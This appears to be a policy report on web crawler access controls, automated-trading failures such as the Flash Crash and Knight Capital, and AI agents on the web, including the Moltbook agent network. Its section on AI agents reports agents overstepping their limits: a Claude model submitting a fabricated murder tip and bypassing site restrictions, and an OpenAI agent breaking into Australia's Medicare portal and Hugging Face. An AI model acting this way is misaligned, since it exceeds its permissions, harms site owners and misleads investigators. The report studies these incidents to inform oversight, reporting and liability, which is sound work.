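A signature identifies an operator but doesn't show whether the operator is honest or what it will do with the page, so somebody still has to decide which operators to trust. The operator of a small crawler can create a key for free, but the key is of little use if no website recognises it. Cloudflare's rules require operators to represent themselves honestly and not abuse their access, and by default it blocks bots it hasn't verified. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across a fifth of the web "a deterrent with teeth", and it is, because the operator can't simply return under a new name. But a mistake by Cloudflare could also shut a university's crawler out of millions of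 websites at once.

Many bots also run on someone else's platform, so a platform's signature may cover thousands of customers. Lee and Becker propose adding a line to each request that names the party behind it, which would let a website refuse one customer without refusing them all. They admit that this may not work for people who can't safely be identified, and suggest that websites may also need ways to limit traffic without learning who sent it.

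### Blocking by default

Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers on new customers' websites unless the owner chooses otherwise. It compares each request with what it knows about bots' names, addresses and behaviour, and refuses those it recognises as coming from training crawlers. Blocked requests never reach the website's own server, so blocking also reduces the server's load, which robots.txt can't guarantee.

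Refusals have become much more common. TechnologyChecker found that the share of crawler requests ending in an error rose from 14.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37.3% a year later. It describes these requests as blocked, but it also counted errors for pages that don't exist, so some of the bots were following dead links. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's websites block AI training and under 1% block search.

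Google is the hardest case because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI training. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put Google's share of referral traffic at about 88%. Most website owners can't give up that traffic, so in practice they can't block Googlebot, even if they object to AI training. They can block a new AI company's crawler without losing the traffic Google sends them. According to Lee and Becker, Google's advantage also gives newer companies a reason to evade blocks to catch up.

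In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September, websites that blocked training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft. A block by one newspaper would hardly affect Google, but a block by a large part of the web might have persuaded it to use separate crawlers for search and training. The change would also have put other people's businesses at serious risk, since any site that kept the setting could have disappeared from search results.

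Cloudflare dropped the plan. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, explains that websites can instead allow these crawlers for search and use robots.txt to refuse training. Google and Apple honour such refusals, and Microsoft plans to do so from early 2027. Cloudflare now relies on robots.txt for the largest crawler on the web, although Weiss and colleagues had described the company's own controls as far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt.

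Many website owners never make these choices. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that Cloudflare now rewrites websites' robots.txt files to match their account settings, and that sites funded by ads refuse AI training by default. This helps owners who would never have edited the file, but it makes robots.txt files weaker evidence of what owners want, because some now record a Cloudflare default that the owner never changed.

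Archives and researchers can lose access even when nobody objects to them in particular. Belson found that CCBot was among the crawlers that popular websites most often excluded completely. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives free copies of the web to academics as well as AI companies. Kim and colleagues cite a warning that such restrictions may make openly available training data worse. A large company can negotiate with publishers or run its own crawler, but a graduate student who depends on Common Crawl usually can't do either.

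Blocking works best against the bots that are easiest to identify. Digiday's *Media Briefing* contrasts the declared bots that go through companies like Cloudflare with a much larger grey market of scrapers that don't. A publisher may therefore block an archive whose bot identifies itself while an undeclared scraper sells copies of the same articles.

### Payment per crawl

A website can charge bots for access instead of letting them in free or blocking them. Cloudflare's system uses a response code, 402, that the web's designers set aside for payments decades ago. When a crawler asks for a page, the website replies with the code and a price. A crawler that accepts sends the request again with a promise to pay, and the website sends the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on, so websites don't have to bill each AI company separately.

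Tech Times reports that Cloudflare's customers send more than a billion of these 402 responses a day. Each one requests payment, but a crawler can leave without paying. Most of the money seems to come from licensing agreements instead. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but say that licensing is still largely negotiated case by case and is unlikely to replace the income publishers have lost.

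Payment terms are also changing quickly. Pay Per Crawl began as a private test in July 2025, and a year later PPC Land described a move to Pay Per Use, which ties payment to whether an AI system cites the page. This seems fairer to an AI company that fetches a page and finds nothing useful in it. But websites can't see the answers an assistant gives in private conversations, so they can't count citations in their own records as they can count visits. Publishers would need a reliable count from the AI company or an intermediary, much as advertisers do when they pay for views. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* page also advertises a waiting list for a service that would let customers charge for any page or dataset and be paid in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

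A website can charge whatever it thinks the crawler's operator will pay, whereas the corrective fees of economic theory would match the harm that each request does. An article may be worth far more to an AI company than it costs the website to send. Charging this way may be a reasonable way to pay writers, but it will also discourage some crawling that would have done almost no harm.

Suppose every website charged a tenth of a cent per page. An AI company that wanted ten billion pages would pay $10 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. A research group that wanted 100 million pages to study the spread of medical rumours would pay $100,000, and might have to abandon the project. A small AI company could still be better off than it is now, because a posted price is open to anyone, while an individual licence requires lawyers and a publisher willing to negotiate.

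Websites could let archives and researchers crawl them for free, as Duke did when it exempted a crawler associated with the Internet Archive from its bans. But applying such an exemption across millions of sites would require a way to recognise who qualifies. Otherwise, an AI company could call itself a research project, or pay one to crawl for it.

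## Investigations of automated failures and who answered for them

Exchanges record which account sent every order. When trading programs fail, investigators can reconstruct the events second by second, and regulators know whom to question. Website owners can rarely reconstruct events in this detail, and they often can't tell who sent a crawler. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic acted on government websites in ways nobody had intended, and the agencies found out from the companies weeks or months later.

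### The Flash Crash

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had unsettled American markets and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to the official report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the company's selling program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

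This rule is sensible as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. Suppose investors trade 20,000 contracts in a minute, so the selling program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast trading programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the selling program doubles its sales to 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

The fast programs did pass contracts around in this way. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They had little room to hold more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 fastest accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

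At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, exactly when the price reached its low for the day (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard monitors stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. A few such sales can push the price down far enough to trigger more. Trading pauses if this chain would move the contract by more than six index points, about half a percent. Trading then restarts with an auction much like the ones Budish and colleagues proposed for everyday trading.

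Futures prices recovered from there, but the trouble had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Many of these were ordinary investors' orders. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

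Exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price, so someone who had sold a share for a quarter of that price got it back, but someone who had sold for half had to accept the loss. No regulator penalised the fund company, because selling quickly without regard to price broke no rule.

### The dispute over causes

The two American regulators involved, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took nearly five months to publish their full explanation of the market events of 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates it to 30 September. One of its lessons, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), was that high trading volume doesn't necessarily mean a market can absorb a large sale. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit".

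Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, argued that the large order was not the problem and that the fast traders' churning made the selling program finish in 20 minutes. The timing partly supports this. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering, so its sales alone can't explain the fall. But low prices had attracted new buyers by then, and the first 35,000 contracts had used up much of what the earlier buyers could hold.

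In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. They were more cautious in the published version, reporting that the link between price changes and the fast traders' buying and selling stayed much the same as on the previous three days, whereas the slower market makers' behaviour changed. Both could be true, since a program can do more harm in a falling market without changing its strategy. But the paper doesn't independently confirm the official report, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC and the report drew on an early version of their analysis.

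Another group of researchers found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the fund company had only posted offers and waited for buyers. But two economists with records of the sale found that half of the fund company's orders were for immediate execution.

In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means posting orders one intends to cancel to make other traders think supply or demand has changed. Sarao used a program to post large sell orders in the same futures market on the day of the crash, and prosecutors said these orders contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. He pleaded guilty in 2016, agreed to give up about $12.9 million, and was sentenced in 2020 to a year of home confinement.

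His plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. He had switched his program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many days when nothing similar happened. The official report hadn't mentioned him. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of completed trades, in which spoofing is easy to miss because spoofers don't intend their orders to become trades.

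### Knight Capital

Investigators have agreed much more readily about Knight Capital, a large American trading firm that nearly collapsed after a software failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to a change Knight had made seven years earlier to its router, the program that sent orders to exchanges. The change broke an old function that Knight no longer used but had not removed. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and when trading opened on 1 August, some customers' orders triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

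Knight's automated trading system sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill, and Knight traded 397 million shares. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it had sold without owning.

Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Once trading began, the router kept running while technicians looked for the fault. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool couldn't stop orders when the firm exceeded its own limits. One attempted repair made the problem worse because staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working.

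Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the router malfunctioned. If the loss built up evenly, an automatic cut-off after two minutes would have prevented about $440 million of it. Exchanges let most of the trades stand, so the traders on the other side kept their gains. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted Knight. Outside investors rescued it within days and took most of the company in return.

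In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, under 3% of what the firm had already lost. By then Knight had become part of KCG Holdings, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine probably gave Knight little additional reason to be careful. It mattered more to other firms, because it was the first penalty under a new rule and the SEC listed in detail what Knight should have done.

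### Who answers for an order

The SEC's market access rule covers brokers, the licensed firms through which everyone else reaches an American stock exchange. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, and it took effect the following year. Brokers must now block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes or duplicates, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule's stated purpose, quoted by Seward & Kissel, another law firm, is to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the broker.

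The rule makes responsibility easy to assign. If a customer's program goes wrong, the exchange and the regulator can act without first finding out who wrote it, because the broker should have checked the program's orders. The broker can then decide whether to trust the customer, demand a deposit or refuse the business.

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those going in. Even a crude one would have detected 4 million orders going out for 212 coming in. The rule requiring controls had been in force for about a year by then, which shows that a legal duty to have controls doesn't ensure that they work. The SEC found that in its own review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they ran as intended, without considering what might happen if the router malfunctioned.

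A broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's 2012 certification left this out. Certification can't stop a bad order, but it makes it harder for the chief executive to say later that the controls were someone else's job. If the executive relies on the kind of review Knight carried out, the requirement may add paperwork but do little for safety.

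After Knight Capital's trading failure, exchanges began offering off switches that cancel all of a firm's orders and block new ones. European law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have their own switches since 2018. Somebody still has to decide when to use the switch. Staff may hesitate, because stopping a program halfway through a complicated trade can cost millions. An automatic limit acts at once, but a low limit will cut off honest traders on busy days, when others most need their offers.

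Controls that block only part of a mistaken order can still prevent most of the damage. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a program that sold the shares in stages. The program had sold about $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and those sales briefly pushed down European share prices. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

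Establishing who is responsible for an automated failure depends on records that identify the sender of each order. In 2010 the many American stock exchanges each kept their own records, which slowed the investigation of that year's Flash Crash. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a combined record of orders in shares and options, and firms began reporting to it in 2020. European rules also require trading firms to record which person or algorithm made each decision.

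### Whether trading halts help

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and to post new offers. The halt in the futures market during the Flash Crash is the usual example of one that worked. Individual shares had no similar safeguard across all exchanges, and some kept falling for several minutes after futures had begun to recover.

This comparison favours the pause but is far from conclusive. The pause starts only after an extreme movement, and extreme movements often reverse on their own. Shares also differed from the futures in other ways. For example, the futures traded on only one exchange, so a single pause stopped all trading in them, while a trader who couldn't sell a share on one exchange could try another.

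Halts can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Both halts took effect on the first day. On the fourth day, the market closed for the day after less than 15 minutes of trading, and regulators dropped the rule that night. Once a halt seemed near, traders had an obvious reason to sell while they still could. Chinese shares were already falling, so the halts weren't the only cause of the losses, but they don't seem to have calmed traders.

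American exchanges adopted trading pauses for individual shares after 2010. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Market makers price a fund by looking at the shares it holds, so pauses in some of those shares made it harder to value the fund. The evidence supports short pauses that traders can't easily anticipate more than long ones triggered at a published level, but there have been too few crashes to test this properly.

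### AI agents on other people's sites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several cases in which its AI model, Claude, took actions it should not have on outside websites. In some cases it submitted sensitive forms, and in others it reached data that a site had restricted or charged for, or ran commands on somebody else's server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal, and said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

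The best-known case involved a form for sending Philadelphia's police information about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about a real murder. The model submitted a message claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

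The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. The police told the Associated Press that they hadn't known about it until Anthropic contacted them (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). They called the delay unacceptable. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also left the police little chance of finding the tip themselves.

In June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company and had failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and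 SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar assurance from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

Both companies took much longer to find the incidents than to report them.

| | Philadelphia police form | Australian Medicare portal |
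|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| The company found out | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, after at most 54 days |
| The company told the agency | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| The public found out | 9 October | 24 September |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the false tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police. The Australian dates come from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges in a timeline.

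The emails show that the Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness after five days, and took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese thought OpenAI had taken too long. He had good reason, since the company waited at least four weeks after documenting the breach and then reported it through the same inbox a member of the public would use.

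Knight's managers could hardly overlook a program that was losing $10 million a minute. The agents' mistakes cost their operators nothing at the time, so the companies learned of them only by searching old records, which in OpenAI's case covered billions of test and training runs. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI also took about a week to notice that another of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the FBI had been told before OpenAI noticed.

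Anthropic's written instructions to the agent in Philadelphia were also a weaker control than the checks required of a broker, because they relied on the model to decide what counted as destructive. A program between the agent and the web could have held every form until a person approved it, as a broker's system can hold an unusual order. This would slow the agent considerably, and testers would probably want exceptions for harmless forms such as search boxes. But Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. That strengthens the case for a control the model can't reinterpret.

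Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic eventually cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, and will keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This worked because Anthropic controlled the agents. The police could at most have closed their form, which would also have shut out genuine witnesses.

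### Why nobody knows how often this happens

The SEC could trace Knight Capital's failure from a code change in 2005 to the last unwanted trade because it all happened inside one firm's systems. The Flash Crash was harder to explain, even with excellent records, because thousands of traders were reacting to one another.

Neither investigation shows how likely another failure is. Estimating that would require knowing how often firms install faulty code and catch it in time, or how often a large automated sale passes without incident, and nobody collects those figures. Investigators also choose cases because the damage was large or the story became public, so they would not normally examine an agent's false tip that ends up in a spam folder.

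Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude broke into outside computer systems during security tests after being told that it was in a simulation. The number of incidents found depended on which runs Anthropic searched. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, found three incidents but missed some runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

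Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million runs is one in 120 million, and four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million. Most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The useful rate would include only runs in which the model could have done harm, but nobody has counted them. A rate from security tests, where Anthropic had turned some safeguards off, also wouldn't apply to an agent that books holidays.

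Public databases have a different weakness, which is that they depend on disclosure and press coverage. The AI Incident Database groups press reports by incident, and it has an entry for the Medicare breach because OpenAI and the Australian government disclosed the breach. A rise in entries could mean that agents are misbehaving more, that companies are searching harder or that journalists have become more interested. A company may publish more incidents than others only because it looks for them.

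### Identifiers

Several proposals would give websites part of what exchanges already have. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that a site should be able to establish which agent is acting, for whom, with what permission and for how long, and that the person or organisation behind the agent should be able to withdraw that permission. Proposals before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, would cover part of this by tying an agent's identity to proof that someone authorised it. A few agents already send signed web requests, but these show only the agent's identity.

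An identifier would have helped Services Australia, whose staff could have looked up whom to call instead of waiting 83 days for an email. It would have been less useful in Philadelphia, because a police tip line has to accept messages from frightened people who won't give their names, so it can't refuse all unidentified messages. The tip line could ask agents to declare themselves and set their messages aside, but that would work only if the agents' operators cooperated.

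Exchanges can insist on identification because they admit only members, but most websites would lose much of their value if they restricted access this way. A tracking code on every agent could also reveal what its owner reads or buys. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry about chains in which one agent hires another on a third company's platform. Even if every step is recorded perfectly, everyone involved might still be able to blame somebody else, so that "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice".

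### Incident reporting

A deadline for reporting incidents would be easier to introduce because it would apply to companies rather than to every website. If operators had to tell an affected site within three days of discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August at the latest instead of 10 September, and Anthropic by 1 October instead of 7 October. The public inbox was a poor place for such a message, so the rule would also need to require a contact that somebody checks at all hours.

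Neither site owner would have heard within the first month unless the company had found the incident sooner. A deadline that starts on discovery may reward companies for not looking. One that starts with the incident avoids this but punishes a company for not noticing something it could reasonably have missed. A compromise would be to require companies to search agents' records regularly, and to start the deadline when a competent search should have found the problem.

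Publishing incidents has drawbacks too. Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations involved in its cases, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A confidential report to the site owner and a regulator, followed by publication after repairs, would address most of that concern. Regulators would also have to decide what is too minor to report, or they could receive thousands of notices about harmless forms. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for it.

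### Operator liability

Making operators pay for the harm their agents do works much like a corrective fee, except that the bill comes afterwards. It doesn't require anyone to approve tasks in advance, and it leaves the operator free to choose the cheapest precautions. The difficulty is that many incidents never come to light. If a breach costs an agency $200,000 in staff time and only one in five is discovered, an operator that pays just for the discovered ones bears on average $40,000 per breach. The payment would have to be $1 million each time to match the full harm:

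payment = harm / chance of discovery

Nobody knows the chance that a hidden breach will be discovered, for the same reasons that incidents are hard to count. The operator can also influence that chance because it holds the records. A flat $1 million penalty would discourage the operator from searching those records for breaches. If outsiders discover one hidden breach in five, charging $200,000 to an operator that reports itself promptly, and well over $1 million to one that doesn't, would mean that an operator could expect to pay less by reporting a breach than by hiding it.

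Some harms are hard to price convincingly. The false tip cost the police very little, but if it had passed the spam filter, detectives might have questioned an innocent person or given a grieving family false hope. Courts can award compensation for distress, but a company might find it cheaper to pay damages occasionally than to supervise its agents.

People also disagree about who should pay. This was simple in the 2026 cases, because the company that had built the model was also running the agent. It is harder when a customer sets the goal for an agent that other companies supply. The customer may have asked for something harmful, or for something ordinary with no means of controlling what followed. Holding the customer responsible can also leave the damaged website without compensation. The operator of TomWikiAssist, for example, probably could not have afforded to repair a large breach.

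One option, modeled on the market access rule, is to make the company that connects the agent to the web answer first, as a broker does for a customer's orders, and let it recover what it paid from whoever was at fault. That company can check the agent's actions before sending them on, keep records and switch the agent off. It would probably also restrict unusual but legitimate uses, and charge unfamiliar customers more or require them to identify themselves. The arrangement would not cover people who run a freely available model on their own computers, because they can connect an agent to the web without such a company.

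## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to read them. It opened on 28 January 2026, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) reports over a million registrations in the first week. Researchers could download much of what the agents wrote, along with old versions of the site's instructions to the agents.

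### How agents take part

An agent can post, comment, vote and start topic communities called submolts. Votes from other agents add up to a score called karma. Most of this activity runs through OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The owner installs a text file with instructions for the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw carries out at regular intervals. Every 30 minutes the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

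Moltbook's owners can edit the site's checklist file and so change the tasks of every agent that follows it. Anyone who took over the file could do the same. This power is unusual; Wikipedia's editors, for example, have to ask an operator to change a bot.

Owners steer their agents too, mostly through a file that describes the agent's personality, and they can add rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tested different personalities, models and restrictions on Moltbook. One set of rules in the study told the agent to start conversations and "not wait for human input". An owner can also tell the agent what to post.

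Moltbook's co-founder Matt Schlicht told NBC News that his AI assistant, Clawd Clawderberg, moderated the site, which included deleting spam and banning abusive accounts. Nobody seems to have measured how well it did this. From 31 January, the rules allowed 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. From 8 February, they also limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours.

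Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in March that it was buying the site. Sobhan (2026), in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, quotes the company as hoping for "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". The founders joined Meta's AI research division. Meta did not disclose the price, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). The agents seem to have kept posting. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, revised in October, analysed over 4 million posts, about three times as many as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by 9 March.

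### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Three days after the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The average is a poor measure of how many agents a typical owner had, because the site did not limit registrations and one person with a simple script could have created most of the accounts. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents.

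The database held a working access key for every agent, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations, some containing keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook closed the holes about three hours after Wiz first made contact, although its early fixes still let outsiders rewrite posts. The site then went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key.

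Zerhoudi and colleagues found that of 106,916 X accounts linked to an agent, all but eight controlled exactly one. This is almost the opposite of the ownership pattern Wiz found, but the two results are compatible because Wiz counted every registration, while Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at agents that had public profiles and a linked owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to an owner as optional.

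Zerhoudi and colleagues overreach in concluding that Moltbook has no bot farms. One person can hold many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in a two-week period, often within a second of one another. Wiz's count of 17,000 owners is the best for the end of January, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable count for any later date.

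### What the agents did

The studies disagree about whether Moltbook has a social life, but they mostly agree about what happened there. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) provides the earliest snapshot, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers the first twelve days. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten public datasets to follow 148,335 agents for a month. In the table, reciprocity is roughly how often an agent that received a comment from another agent ever replied to that agent.

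| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Main measures | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | Replies, copied text | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | Comment network, upvotes | About 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 1.04 million | 3.16 million | Similar posts, complaints, response to votes | 2.9% |
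| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1.31 million | 6.71 million | Argument, voting, response to rule changes | 3.3% |

Holtz's figure is higher partly because he counted replies to comments. If one agent comments on a post and the agent who wrote the post replies to the comment, Holtz counts an exchange, but Price and colleagues do not, because they could see only comments made directly on posts. All four figures are below the 22–60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human platforms.

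None of the collections is complete. Feng and colleagues have about 371,000 posts for 9 February alone, more than twice the number on the busiest day in the larger dataset that Zerhoudi and colleagues used.

Most agents didn't stay long, and a ban or a bad reputation can't deter an agent that won't return. Price and colleagues observed a typical account's first and last actions only about two and a half minutes apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive by the end of their study.

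Attention was extremely unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that the top 10% of posts drew 96.64% of upvotes. The scores are suspect, so this may not mean that the agents had picked out leaders. Karma ran as high as 14.6 million in the data that Feng and colleagues used, while the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected total about 4 million. Outsiders could also edit the database until 1 February.

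De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found other patterns familiar from human sites, such as interest in a post fading over time. But upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments, unlike in human behaviour. Holtz warns that such large-scale regularities also appear in networks that aren't social, so he puts more weight on whether agents reply to each other.

### What counts as a norm

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents converge on community norms and enforce them, while Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that social life largely fails to emerge. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups counted different things.

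Feng and colleagues define convergence as posts in a community resembling each other. They grouped the posts in 189 communities by meaning and used a language model to judge whether the posts at the centre of each group followed a clear norm. In 130 communities, at least one group did. But 57% of the posts in their data were near-identical snippets of code for mbc-20, a system for creating and trading digital tokens on Moltbook, and their method counts such spam as a norm. They also used the token posts to check the language model's judgement. This check shows that the model can recognise a repeated format, but not that any agent expected others to use that format.

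Spam can't explain the whole result. Token posts could have reached at most 76 of the 189 communities, so at least 54 of the 130 must have had some other recurring pattern. That pattern could still be just copying, since Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates.

Complaints are better evidence of a norm, because a norm depends on disapproval. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts outside the cryptocurrency communities that discussed the token spam, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of code. Some complaints came from communities that the spam hadn't reached. Feng and colleagues also cite Manik and Wang, who found that posts telling agents to do something were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour.

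Some agents did object to others' conduct. But they made only 305 complaints, compared with nearly 600,000 token posts, and Feng and colleagues didn't test whether any spammer stopped. Moltbook's instructions also advised agents to correct posts that were wrong, so the complaints don't show that the agents had developed the expectation among themselves.

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for disapproval in votes and arguments, and found hardly any. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had a downvote. A program trained on human debates classified 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative relation to the post, 34.2% as supporting it and 0.01% as disagreeing. The 64.6% is only weak evidence that agents ignore the posts they comment on, because greetings and thanks don't argue for anything either, and the researchers didn't run the program on Reddit for comparison. The 0.01% is hard to believe,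 because Feng and colleagues, using a language model, found hostility in at least 3.6% of comments. Hostility isn't the same as reasoned disagreement, but the gap is so wide that at least one of the tools is probably misclassifying comments.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, applied a stricter test by asking whether taking part changed an agent's behaviour beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. The site's average content settled within days, but individual agents kept writing in their own ways and didn't adapt to votes or to the agents they talked to. An agent can complain about spam without changing its behaviour in this way, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence of complaints.

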